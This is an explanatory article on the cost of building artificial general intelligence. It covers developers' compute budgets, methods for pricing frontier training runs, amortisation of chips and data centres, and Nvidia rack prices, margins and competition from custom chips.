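# What it costs to build artificial general intelligence: chips, data centres, power and researchers' pay

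## What an AGI project has to pay for

An AGI project is an organisation trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work. The largest are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind; and the AI laboratories of Meta and SpaceX. Each of these companies is a developer, meaning that it trains frontier models, which are among the most capable models at a given date. Rivals release better models within months, so a developer that stops training new ones soon falls behind.

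Nobody can put a price on AGI, because nobody knows how much more work it will take. It is easier to establish what the companies trying to build it spend each year. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million for all of 2023. Compute means computing power, and people in the field measure it in arithmetic operations, hours of chip time or dollars spent. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry, published You's analysis. Many of the public figures on what AI costs are Epoch AI's estimates, because developers disclose little.

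### Compute and its uses

AI compute comes from accelerators, chips designed for the arithmetic of AI. A neural network, the kind of program behind every current frontier model, consists mostly of very large tables of numbers, and running one takes an enormous number of multiplications and additions. An accelerator does thousands of these at once, while an ordinary processor does a few. The most common accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. Google designs its own, called tensor processing units (TPUs).

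Chips differ greatly in speed, so analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents rather than simply counting them. The H100 is an Nvidia GPU from 2022 rated at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* counts a chip with twice that rating as two H100s. The ratings are theoretical maximums that real workloads do not reach.

Developers use compute in three ways. One is the final training run, which produces the version of a model that the company releases. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), describes the run's two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it learns skills such as writing code and solving science problems.

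Other research covers everything around that run, including experiments at various scales, generating synthetic data (text that one model writes to train another), testing ideas before committing to a big run, and developing models that are never released (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). Final training runs and other research together make up research compute. Headlines about the cost of training a model often refer only to the final run, which leaves out most of what the developer spent on creating the model.

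Inference means running a trained model to answer users or do work. A final training run costs the same however many people use the model, but inference costs rise with use. OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Developers seldom publish this split, although Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public should be able to follow it.

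These uses of compute differ in purpose, but the calculation may be the same. Reinforcement learning and making synthetic data both consist largely of running the model on practice problems. They count as research, even though the chips do the same thing when the model answers a customer.

### Why developers buy more each year

More compute has gone together with better models, and it also lets a developer serve more paying users. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes a loop in which compute leads to better models, better models bring more usage and revenue, and the revenue pays for more compute. Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, reports in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026) that the company's compute grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025, while its annualised revenue grew from $2 billion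 to more than $20 billion. She infers that more compute would have brought in customers faster. But compute and revenue would also rise together if the customers came first and the chips followed, so these figures alone don't show that a lack of compute held back growth. Better evidence of a shortage is an estimate from May 2026, in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, that demand for tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

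It is also hard to separate the effect of compute on model quality from the effect of better algorithms. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tracks their "time horizon", which is the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long those tasks take a skilled person. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) starts from the fact that time horizon and compute have both grown exponentially since 2019. Algorithms improved over the same years, though, and Kaplan holds that algorithmic progress has contributed most of the recent growth in capabilities. He still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both views can be right if better algorithms come from experiments, since experiments need chips. Whitfill and colleagues include this effect in their model by letting investment in compute spill over into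 algorithmic progress. On that account, a developer that cut its compute would have smaller training runs now and fewer new ideas later.

### Chips, data centres, power and pay

The bill has four main items.

Chip costs cover the accelerators, the servers that hold them, the network that connects them and the memory that supplies their data. Memory has become a separate cost problem. A Federal Reserve staff note (2026) describes high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that sits beside an accelerator, as an increasingly binding constraint as models grow.

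An AI data centre is a building, or a group of neighbouring buildings under one owner or operator, that houses this hardware. Epoch AI counts buildings up to about ten kilometres apart as one site. The cost of a data centre includes the shell, cooling and electrical equipment, substation and land.

Power is the electricity itself, which a data centre buys every hour it runs. Pay covers researchers and engineers, and a good part of it is equity compensation, meaning shares or rights to shares.

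*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimated the cost of developing several frontier models, including experiments. Computing hardware made up 47–64% of the total, research and development staff 29–49%, and energy only 2–6%. Leaving out equity reduced the staff share to 19–33%. Equity takes no cash out of the company, but it leaves existing shareholders owning a smaller part of the business. The breakdown has no separate line for buildings and leaves out inference, and compute budgets have multiplied since, so the percentages are a poor guide to any developer's accounts today. Electricity costs much less than the chips that use it, but chips sit idle if a data centre cannot get enough power.

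### Buying and renting

Staff pay and electricity are yearly costs. Chips and buildings are assets that a company can buy or rent. A buyer pays the whole price at the start as capital expenditure, which is money spent on things that last for years. A renter pays a cloud company, which owns data centres and sells the use of them. Frontier developers usually rent under a compute commitment, an often non-cancellable contract to pay for future compute.

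OpenAI and Anthropic rent virtually all their compute from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory belong to parent companies that own enormous numbers of chips but also need them for other products and, in Google's case, for cloud customers. Epoch AI reports that SpaceX owns data centres for its own models and has begun renting out some of the capacity to customers including Anthropic and Google.

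A cloud company that rents out chips has to recover their purchase price, its financing costs and a profit from the rent. Renting therefore doesn't make the chips cheaper to produce, but it changes who raises the money and who owns the hardware if demand disappoints. Friar describes OpenAI's approach as "partnering rather than owning", which keeps the assets and much of the debt on other companies' books. She also says that securing compute takes commitments made years ahead. Longer and firmer contracts shift more of the owner's risk back to the renter.

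### Turning a price into a yearly cost

To compare an owner with a renter, or chips with salaries, one has to convert a purchase price into a cost per year. This is amortisation: charging to each period its part of an asset's price. The usual tool is the capital recovery factor (CRF):

CRF = r(1+r)^n / ((1+r)^n − 1)

Here r is the yearly cost of capital, the return that lenders and shareholders require, and n is the asset's life in years. Multiplying the purchase price by the CRF gives the asset's yearly cost.

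The formula comes from a loan. Suppose a company borrows a price P and repays it in n equal yearly payments of A. A payment due in t years is worth only A/(1+r)^t today, because that smaller sum, invested at the rate r, would grow to A by then. The payments, at today's value, have to add up to the price:

P = A/(1+r) + A/(1+r)^2 + … + A/(1+r)^n

The right-hand side is a geometric series. Summing it and solving for A/P gives the CRF.

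Take an asset that costs $100, with a cost of capital of 7%. Over five years the CRF is 0.244, so the asset costs about $24 a year. The payment stays the same, but its make-up shifts from interest towards repayment:

| Year | Owed at start | Interest at 7% | Repayment | Owed at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100.00 | $7.00 | $17.39 | $82.61 |
| 2 | $82.61 | $5.78 | $18.61 | $64.00 |
| 3 | $64.00 | $4.48 | $19.91 | $44.10 |
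| 4 | $44.10 | $3.09 | $21.30 | $22.79 |
| 5 | $22.79 | $1.60 | $22.79 | $0.00 |

The same $100 spread over 15 years costs about $11 a year. Land does not wear out, so $100 of it costs only the $7 a year that the money could have earned elsewhere.

This is why chips make up a larger share of the yearly cost than of the construction budget. If a company spends $100 on chips with a five-year life and $100 on a building with a 15-year life, the chips account for about 69% of the yearly cost. Epoch AI's cost model of a large data centre uses factors of 0.24 for servers and networking and 0.13 for the buildings.

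The result depends heavily on n, which for accelerators is a guess about the future. At 7%, a $100 chip costs about $38 a year if it lasts three years and about $19 if it lasts seven. A chip may still work after seven years but earn very little, because newer ones do the same job with less electricity. The CRF also spreads the cost evenly, whereas the rent a chip can earn tends to fall as it ages. Company accounts mostly divide the price by the number of years, which gives $20 a year for the five-year asset, and record interest separately. A depreciation figure from an annual report is therefore lower than a CRF figure for the same chips, even when both assume the same life.

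### Why the industry counts in gigawatts

A gigawatt is a rate of electricity use equal to one billion watts. The 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI reported for the end of 2025 would supply roughly 1.5 million average American homes. Developers and cloud companies measure a data centre's size in gigawatts because electrical capacity is its most stable feature. Chip prices change, and an owner may replace the chips several times, but the grid connection, substation and cooling system set a limit that takes years to raise. Outsiders can also estimate a site's capacity from permits and satellite images, while the number of chips inside is usually secret.

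The gigawatt is an imperfect unit because it supports more computing every year as chips become more efficient. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's fleet grew from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to about 1.7 million at the end of 2025, a 17-fold increase on 9.5 times the power. By those figures, a gigawatt ran roughly half a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and about 900,000 two years later.

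Companies also do not always mean the same thing by a gigawatt. IT power is the capacity of the computing equipment alone, while facility power adds cooling and electrical losses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the cost of a typical site at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power but closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power. Figures for two sites can be compared only if they use the same definition.

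### The present scale

Investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking came to 1.4% of US gross domestic product (GDP) in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7%. Isabel Juniewicz published this estimate in June, and it appears in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. It adds together data centre construction, networking equipment and US spending on computers above its 2015–2022 trend. Epoch AI acknowledges that the above-trend spending may include some ordinary office computers. The estimate may also miss some AI spending if companies have cut back on other machines to pay for it. Official figures point to continued growth since then. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that investment in computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter.

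The 1.4% measures spending, and the boost to American output is smaller because much of the equipment is imported. It also covers far more than AGI projects. OpenAI used only about 10–15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*. Epoch AI estimates the combined share of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (now part of SpaceX) at 20–30% for that year.

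## OpenAI and the cost of developing a frontier model

OpenAI does not publish what its models cost to make. Outside researchers estimate the cost from chip counts, rental prices and press reports, and their estimates depend heavily on which expenses they include. For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* gives both $40 million and $800 million. The lower figure covers hardware depreciation and electricity for the final training run. The higher figure is the price of buying the same chips, servers and network outright.

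### Three ways to price a model

Ben Cottier and colleagues, who made both estimates, used three costing methods. The first charges a training run for the value that its hardware loses while the run lasts. Each year, buyers get about 38% more computing for their money, so a chip is worth only about 72% of its purchase price a year later. For a run that is short compared with a chip's life, the cost is approximately:

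cost per chip ≈ value at the start × (hours used / 8,760) × 0.32

Here 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and 0.32 is the yearly rate at which the chip loses value. Suppose a new chip, with its share of the server and network, costs $30,000. A run that keeps it busy for 100 days costs about $2,650, or 9% of the price. This is how a run on $800 million of hardware can cost $40 million. Unlike the capital recovery factor, the method leaves out interest, so it understates the cost to a company that has to borrow.

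The second method multiplies the hours of chip time by a cloud company's hourly price. It gave costs about twice as high on average. Cottier and colleagues consider these costs overestimates, because developers usually own their chips or negotiate private terms. OpenAI rented from Microsoft on private terms, so its bill for the GPT-4 run was probably between the two estimates.

The third method covers the whole development of a model, including experiments, failed attempts and staff. Cottier and colleagues applied it to only four models, since it requires a list of the people who worked on each one. For GPT-3, they estimated the amortised hardware cost at $4 million, and the published list had 25 contributors. For GPT-4, three and a half years later, they estimated $90 million, and the list had 284 contributors. Staff costs had grown almost as fast as hardware costs, so staff's share of the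 total changed little.

The staff estimates are rough. For most of the models, Cottier and colleagues assumed that a typical contributor spent about a fifth of their working time on the model, with a plausible range of 5% to 80%. They used a median compensation of $330,000 a year, far below what the most sought-after researchers have earned since 2025. Their split between hardware and staff describes models from 2020 to 2023. Newer figures are hard to get, and when Epoch AI broke down Anthropic's more recent expenses, it could not separate staff from other costs.

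### The forecast of billion-dollar runs

Cottier and colleagues applied the first method to 41 models published between late 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten that had used the most training compute when it came out. The cost of the final run grew by a factor of 2.4 a year (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9). Estimates based on rental prices were much higher for individual models but grew at almost the same rate, a factor of 2.5 a year.

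Extending this trend from GPT-4's $40 million gives a final training run costing about $1 billion at the start of 2027. Because the projection covers almost four years, it is sensitive to the growth rate. Growth of 2.0 times a year gives about $560 million, and 2.9 times a year gives $2.3 billion. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in April 2024 that a single run would cost close to $1 billion that same year.

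### From operations to dollars

Checking the forecast takes a price for more recent runs. Outsiders often have an estimate of how many arithmetic operations a run took, and Denain and Wu convert such estimates into dollars with this formula:

cost = operations / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak speed is the number of operations per second that the manufacturer claims for the chip. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed that the chip reaches on real work. Multiplying peak speed by utilisation and by 3,600, the number of seconds in an hour, gives the operations a chip completes in an hour. Dividing the total number of operations by this figure gives the number of chip-hours.

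Denain and Wu use the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips but the same peak speed, 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 25% utilisation, one chip completes about 8.9 × 10^17 operations an hour. A run of 10^26 operations therefore needs about 112 million chip-hours, which 50,000 chips would supply in about 94 days. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $225 million.

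Neither the utilisation nor the price is known precisely. For pretraining, Denain and Wu use a utilisation of 15% to 35% and a price of $1.50 to $3. The table shows what the same 10^26 operations cost under different assumptions, including the lower utilisation typical of reinforcement learning.

| Utilisation | $1.50 an hour | $2 an hour | $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | $120 million | $160 million | $241 million |
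| 25% | $169 million | $225 million | $337 million |
| 15% | $281 million | $375 million | $562 million |
| 10% (reinforcement learning) | $421 million | $562 million | $843 million |
| 5% (reinforcement learning) | $843 million | $1,124 million | $1,685 million |

For pretraining alone, the most expensive combination costs almost five times as much as the cheapest. The cost also depends on the arithmetic format. An H100 does twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so at the same utilisation a run of 10^26 8-bit operations would cost about half as much as one of 10^26 16-bit operations.

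Reinforcement learning costs more per operation than pretraining because it leaves much of the chips' computing capacity idle. In pretraining, the text already exists, so a chip can process thousands of words at once. In reinforcement learning, the model first has to write its own attempts at a problem, one token at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, from memory again, which often takes longer than the arithmetic.

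It is uncertain how much lower utilisation is during reinforcement learning. Denain and Wu give a range of 5–20% in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix. The figure used has a large effect on the estimated cost of a model trained with a lot of reinforcement learning. If pretraining runs at 25% utilisation and reinforcement learning at 10%, and reinforcement learning takes 30% as many operations as pretraining, the two together cost 75% more than pretraining alone.

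### What recent runs cost

Epoch AI estimated the cost of training GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained in 2024, from the hardware instead of the operation count, because it had better evidence about the hardware. Satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, and a third party's estimate suggested a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s. The run probably lasted between 90 and 165 days. With the same range of rental prices, the middle of these estimates gives roughly $390 million. That is close to the trend. If GPT-4 would have cost about $80 million at rental prices, twice its amortised cost, growth of 2.5 times a year implies about $500 million two years later.

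The most direct evidence about 2026 comes from Anthropic. Kaplan disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released this year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that many used "considerably less". He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the online forum LessWrong, relays a clarification that the count includes reinforcement learning. At the middle assumptions in the table, a run just under the limit would cost about $225 million if it were all pretraining, or about $390 million if half of the operations were reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation.

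Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of model sizes, had estimated that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took 3 × 10^26 8-bit operations to train, partly by working backwards from what Anthropic earns on inference. In his reply to backslashN, he lowers his estimate of the hardware used from about 50,000 H100s to about 25,000. He also points out that the word "most" allows for the possibility that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26 operations. His working assumption is that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 16-bit operations, which would cost around $670 million at the formula's middle values. He guesses that a bigger pretraining run, which Anthropic has postponed to January 2027, will take about 1.5 × 10^27. That would cost $3.4 billion on the same chips at the same prices, although newer chips should make it cheaper.

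The forecast was for amortised cost, which is about half the rental price, so the comparable figure for Fable 5 would be nearer $340 million. On these numbers, billion-dollar training runs are arriving somewhat later than Cottier and colleagues expected, and only for the very largest models. But the Fable 5 figure rests on one person's guess about the model's size.

Reinforcement learning helps explain how models kept improving without ever-larger runs. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports comparisons that Kaplan published alongside his statement. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better at pretraining than o3, which OpenAI trained to reason at length, but it scored 137 on the index, compared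 with 149 for o3. The tests behind these scores used different settings, so small gaps mean little.

The earlier models in o3's series were also cheap to train. Epoch AI assumed that the extra training for each took between 1% and 30% of the operations used for the model it started from, probably GPT-4o or its smaller version. GPT-4o itself took an estimated 1 to 5 × 10^25 operations. Even allowing for low utilisation, the extra training cost much less than training GPT-4.5. The cost of a final run doesn't include the research OpenAI needed to work out how to do this kind of training.

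### The research around the final run

Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model took 1.2 to 4 times as much compute in total as its final training run. They based this on GPT-3, two models whose makers had documented the work in detail, and Meta's AI infrastructure. The multiple appears to be much higher for a company's whole research programme. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which the final training runs of released models accounted for about a tenth. The two ratios aren't strictly comparable, because a company's budget also covers basic research and models it never releases.

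The $5 billion comes from reports in *The Information* and *The New York Times* about documents OpenAI had shown to investors. OpenAI's accounts listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research compute amortised over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years, so OpenAI would have bought $2 billion of research compute in 2024. If it meant three years, the total would be $6 billion and the final runs would account for about 8% of it. Epoch AI added training and research together because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates them.

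The documents date from September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter were projections. Epoch AI checked whether the overall level was plausible. OpenAI had revenue of about $3.7 billion that year and made a large loss, which fits compute spending of around $6 billion. The reported $1.8 billion for inference would also leave a plausible profit margin on serving customers.

Epoch AI added up the estimated cost of the final training runs for models that OpenAI released or announced from the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025, a period chosen to allow for the time between training a model and launching it. The total was about $500 million, most of it for GPT-4.5. The other $4.5 billion paid for the rest of the research.

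One company in one year could easily be an exception. Denain and Wu tested the pattern on MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers that listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Their listing documents showed that MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in the four quarters to September 2025, and Z.ai spent $216 million in the year to June 2025.

Denain and Wu compared each sum with the cost of the final runs of the models that the company released one quarter later. They priced the runs with the formula above. To allow for uncertainty, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with random values for price and utilisation, and for the number of operations where a company had disclosed too little. Within each repetition, they used the same price and utilisation for all the models, because those depend mostly on market conditions at the time.

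Final runs made up 22.6% of research compute at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. The error bars on all three are wide. Much of MiniMax's share comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the final runs of the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. This is probably too low, because the total still includes the research behind those models. Z.ai's share is probably too high, because the spending it disclosed covers the compute it rented but not the hardware it owns.

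Even with errors of this size, most of the spending at all three companies would fall outside the final training runs. This finding is more reliable than the exact percentages, and it holds across firms with very different budgets and business models. Experiments leave chips idle more often, because jobs fail and researchers need time to find out why, so research accounts for a smaller share of computation than of spending.

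A competitor that can learn from the leaders may be able to skip some of the experiments, but it still has to pay for the final run. If that were the main influence on how companies divide their spending, both Chinese companies should have spent a larger share than OpenAI on final runs. MiniMax apparently did, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's.

### OpenAI's compute budget since 2024

OpenAI spent nearly $7 billion on research and inference compute in 2024. Epoch AI reports that the company has committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. This puts the 2025 budget at about $17 billion. OpenAI's compute spending has been growing about threefold a year, a little more slowly than Anthropic's (You).

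At $2 per H100-hour, OpenAI's $50 billion budget would rent roughly 2.9 million H100s for a year. The company had the equivalent of about 1.7 million at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so the budget is about what it would need if its fleet kept growing quickly. A final run of 10^26 operations would take less than half a percent of those chip-hours. OpenAI could afford many such runs, and most of its budget goes to other work.

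OpenAI's longer-term plans for compute spending have changed several times. *OpenAI Tempers Compute Spending Target To $600 Billion* (Mathew, 2026) cites a CNBC report that OpenAI told investors in February it expected to spend about $600 billion on compute through 2030. Chief executive Sam Altman had earlier spoken of about $1.4 trillion for compute and data centres. The two totals may not cover the same years or kinds of spending, so the cut may be smaller than it looks. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a September newsletter comparing OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute plans, gives a newer total of $750 billion.

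A plan of $600 billion would still mean a sharp slowdown in spending growth. If the total covers 2026 to 2030 and begins with $50 billion this year, spending has to grow by about 45% a year to reach it. If spending kept tripling each year, as it has recently, OpenAI would pass $600 billion before the end of 2028. Growth of 45% a year would bring annual compute spending to about $220 billion in 2030, almost four-fifths of the $280 billion or more in revenue that OpenAI projected for that year.

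OpenAI does not have to spend the whole amount if customers don't arrive. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals its data center capacity tripled to 1.9GW in 2025* (2026), Friar said the company commits capital "in tranches against real demand signals". It therefore has some room to slow down, although compute it has already contracted for is harder to cut.

In *An update on AI’s most important number*, You and Bye (2026) put OpenAI's annualised revenue at more than $40 billion in August, up from $13 billion a year earlier. Radar Digital later described its revenue as stagnant in a headline. Even at the August rate, a full year's revenue would not cover the $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to compute in 2026, so investors and lenders must cover the difference and salaries.

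## The Nvidia rack and the price of AI chips

Accelerators are the largest single cost of an AI data centre, and Nvidia sells more of them than any other company. It now sells its leading chips mainly in complete machines. The GB200 NVL72 is a cabinet, or rack, of 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors (CPUs) that work as one computer. Its GPUs are from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which replaced Hopper, the generation of the H100. Nvidia began shipping Blackwell's successor, Vera Rubin, in August 2026.

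Nvidia joins so many chips together because the largest models do not fit on one. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 1,000 gigabytes if each parameter occupies one byte, while a GPU in this rack has 186 gigabytes of fast memory. The model has to be split across several chips, which exchange intermediate results for every token they produce. Switches and cables inside the rack carry this traffic fast enough for the GPUs to share their memory, which totals 13,392 gigabytes according to SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm. SemiAnalysis estimates that the rack draws about 124 kilowatts, roughly as much as a hundred average American homes.

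### Inside the rack

Each GPU combines three expensive components. The logic die is the silicon that does the arithmetic, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes it to Nvidia's design. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of vertical stacks of memory chips. Advanced packaging joins the dies and the stacks on a shared base with very fine wiring.

Epoch AI's *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates that memory for the B200, a Blackwell GPU, costs about $2,900 and packaging $1,100. The logic die, which does the computing, accounts for less than 15% of the total. The remainder covers smaller components and packaging losses, because when the last stage of assembly fails, the maker may have to scrap expensive memory along with the other parts. Memory costs so much because the B200 carries 192 gigabytes of it, 2.4 times as much as the H100, and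 of a faster kind. Without it, the logic die would be idle much of the time.

The rest of the rack holds the CPUs, the switches that link the GPUs, network cards that connect the rack to others, power supplies and a liquid cooling system. The cooling parts are cheap by comparison. The investment firm Wing VC's guide *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that they cost $42,000 in a GB200 rack.

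### What a rack costs

*How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports an estimate by the brokerage Bernstein of $5.9 million per GB200 rack, including the rack's share of the data centre around it. The compute hardware costs $3.4 million, and buildings, electrical equipment and cooling make up the other $2.5 million. GPUs account for 39% of the total, or about $2.3 million, networking for 13% and CPUs for 3%. Mechanical and electrical systems together make up almost a third.

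Bernstein's figures work out at about $32,000 per GPU. Epoch AI's production cost of $6,400 and estimated 80% profit margin on the chip give the same price. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, once gave a range of $30,000 to $40,000 but later clarified, according to Tom's Hardware, that prices vary because Nvidia does not sell just the chip.

Prices have risen steeply since then. Morgan Stanley estimates that large cloud companies will pay about $7.8 million for a Vera Rubin rack, compared with about $4 million for the GB300, an improved Blackwell rack, according to Tom's Hardware. Zafar's *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million* reports Bernstein's higher estimate for Vera Rubin. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports the same $9.1 million figure from Foxconn, which assembles racks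 for Nvidia. Nvidia plans to release Rubin Ultra in 2027, and Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin Ultra rack costs could reach $21 million* gives an average selling price that would be more than double Vera Rubin's.

| Rack | Estimate by | Price |
|---|---|---|
| GB200 | Bernstein, October 2025 | $3.4 million |
| GB300 | Morgan Stanley | about $4 million |
| GB300 | Wing VC | about $5 million, or $5.7 million installed |
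| Vera Rubin | Morgan Stanley | $7.8 million |
| Vera Rubin | Bernstein; Foxconn | $9.1 million |
| Rubin Ultra | Digital Citizen | about $21 million |

PC Gamer points out that Morgan Stanley's $7.8 million is what cloud companies pay for a rack, including Nvidia's markup. Some reports call it a bill of materials, which sounds like Nvidia's own cost. The estimate allots $55,000 to each of the 72 GPUs and $5,000 to each CPU. Mujtaba reports in *NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge* that memory adds about $2 million, 435% more than in the previous generation. The price of the GPUs rose by 57%. By these figures, memory added about $1.6 million to the price of a rack and the GPUs about $1.4 million. The circuit boards went from $35,100 to $116,730.

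A Rubin rack also uses much more power than a GB200 rack, so fewer fit within a given power capacity. Bernstein's figures imply about 5,900 GB200 racks per gigawatt, with compute hardware worth about $20 billion. Foxconn expects 3,557 Rubin racks per gigawatt, which would cost $32 billion at $9.1 million each. The price of a rack has risen about 2.7-fold, but spending on racks per gigawatt only 1.6-fold. Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) gives the same 1.6-fold increase from Blackwell to Vera Rubin, with expected revenue per gigawatt rising from $25 billion to $40 billion, compared with $18 billion for Hopper.

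### Nvidia's margin

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after a company pays to make what it sold. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion and a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. Its products cost about $29 billion to make, and customers paid four times that. Operating expenses, which include research on future chips, were another $9.2 billion, leaving two-thirds of revenue as operating profit.

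Epoch AI's 80% figure is higher than Nvidia's reported margin because it covers only the GPU module. The reported margin also covers complete racks, and Nvidia probably earns a lower margin on the cables, boards and power supplies it buys from other manufacturers.

Bernstein estimated that Nvidia's gross profit made up about 29% of all spending on a GB200 data centre. On that estimate, about $1.7 million of the $5.9 million a buyer paid for a rack was Nvidia's gross profit, almost as much as the buyer paid for all the mechanical and electrical systems.

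### Why the margin lasts

Profits this large would usually attract competitors who charge less, but software is one obstacle. Programmers have written AI software for many years on CUDA, Nvidia's system for running general calculations on its GPUs, and moving to another chip means rewriting and retuning part of it. Nvidia also argues that its chips can run every model, at every stage from preparing data to serving customers. If a tenant leaves, the owner of an Nvidia rack can rent it to another tenant for a different purpose. That makes the racks easier to finance, since a lender has to consider what the racks would earn if the borrower failed.

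Many buyers also have no practical alternative. Designing a chip takes a large specialist team, and the expense pays off only for a company that buys a great many chips. Smaller cloud companies, industrial firms and other enterprises bought $47.5 billion of the $107.6 billion of data centre products Nvidia sold in the October quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Nvidia sells them a complete system and helps them install it.

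Supply is the most concrete barrier. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* shows that its commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity grew from $119 billion to $279 billion in the three months to July 2026, mostly because it ordered memory. About $267 billion of that falls due by January 2029. By October the total was $390 billion, according to Shilov (2026), *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, and other reports of the results. That would cover Nvidia's costs for more than three years at the October quarter's rate of production. A rival that wants to make accelerators in large numbers needs memory from the same suppliers, and Nvidia has already reserved much of their output. In return, Nvidia has to honour these contracts even if demand falls.

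SiliconANGLE's *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (2026) argues that Nvidia's advantage has always come from the systems, software and supply chain around its chips, not the chips themselves. Its analyst, Zeus Kerravala, regards Huang's resignation as the first real test of this view, and notes that Nvidia then raised its growth forecast for the next fiscal year from about 70% to about 75%. The forecast is weak evidence for the view, since it came days after Huang left and the orders behind it predate his departure. It does show how far ahead customers and suppliers have committed.

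Nvidia also uses its profits to secure future customers. It has invested nearly $50 billion in frontier developers, and it has guaranteed payments on a 4.25-gigawatt campus in Ohio that OpenAI will lease. In return, the campus will use only Nvidia hardware for 20 years, with limited exceptions.

### Custom chips

Large buyers can avoid part of Nvidia's margin by using Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. A company that designs its own accelerator usually pays a partner, such as Broadcom, to turn the design into a product. Bernstein assumes these partners earn a margin of about 50%, compared with about 70% for Nvidia in its analysis.

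Buying GPUs from a supplier with a lower margin saves less than the difference in margins might suggest, because the other parts of the site cost the same whoever designed the chips. Suppose a GB200 site costs $100, of which $39 goes on GPUs. At a 70% margin, the GPUs cost $11.70 to make. A supplier with a 50% margin would charge $23.40 for the same chips, which cuts the cost of the site to about $84. The same budget then buys almost 19% more racks, which is Bernstein's figure. Even if the chips were sold at production cost, the site would cost only 27% less.

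The saving depends on Nvidia's true margin. If the margin on the GPU is 80%, as Epoch AI estimates, switching to a supplier with a 50% margin saves about 23%. But the calculation leaves out the cost of designing the replacement chip and assumes that it performs as well as Nvidia's. A slower chip needs more racks, buildings and power for the same work, which can cancel out the saving. Google and Amazon don't publish what their chips cost to make, so outsiders cannot check these estimates against actual costs.

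Huang said many custom chips are built for inference in a single cloud, while Nvidia's can do any kind of AI work anywhere. That doesn't fit Google, which trains its Gemini models on TPUs. It better fits a company that has just started designing chips. OpenAI has its own chip, Jalapeño, and an analyst on Nvidia's August call mentioned OpenAI's claim that the chip is better than Blackwell. By then, Nvidia was already shipping Blackwell's successor, Vera Rubin.

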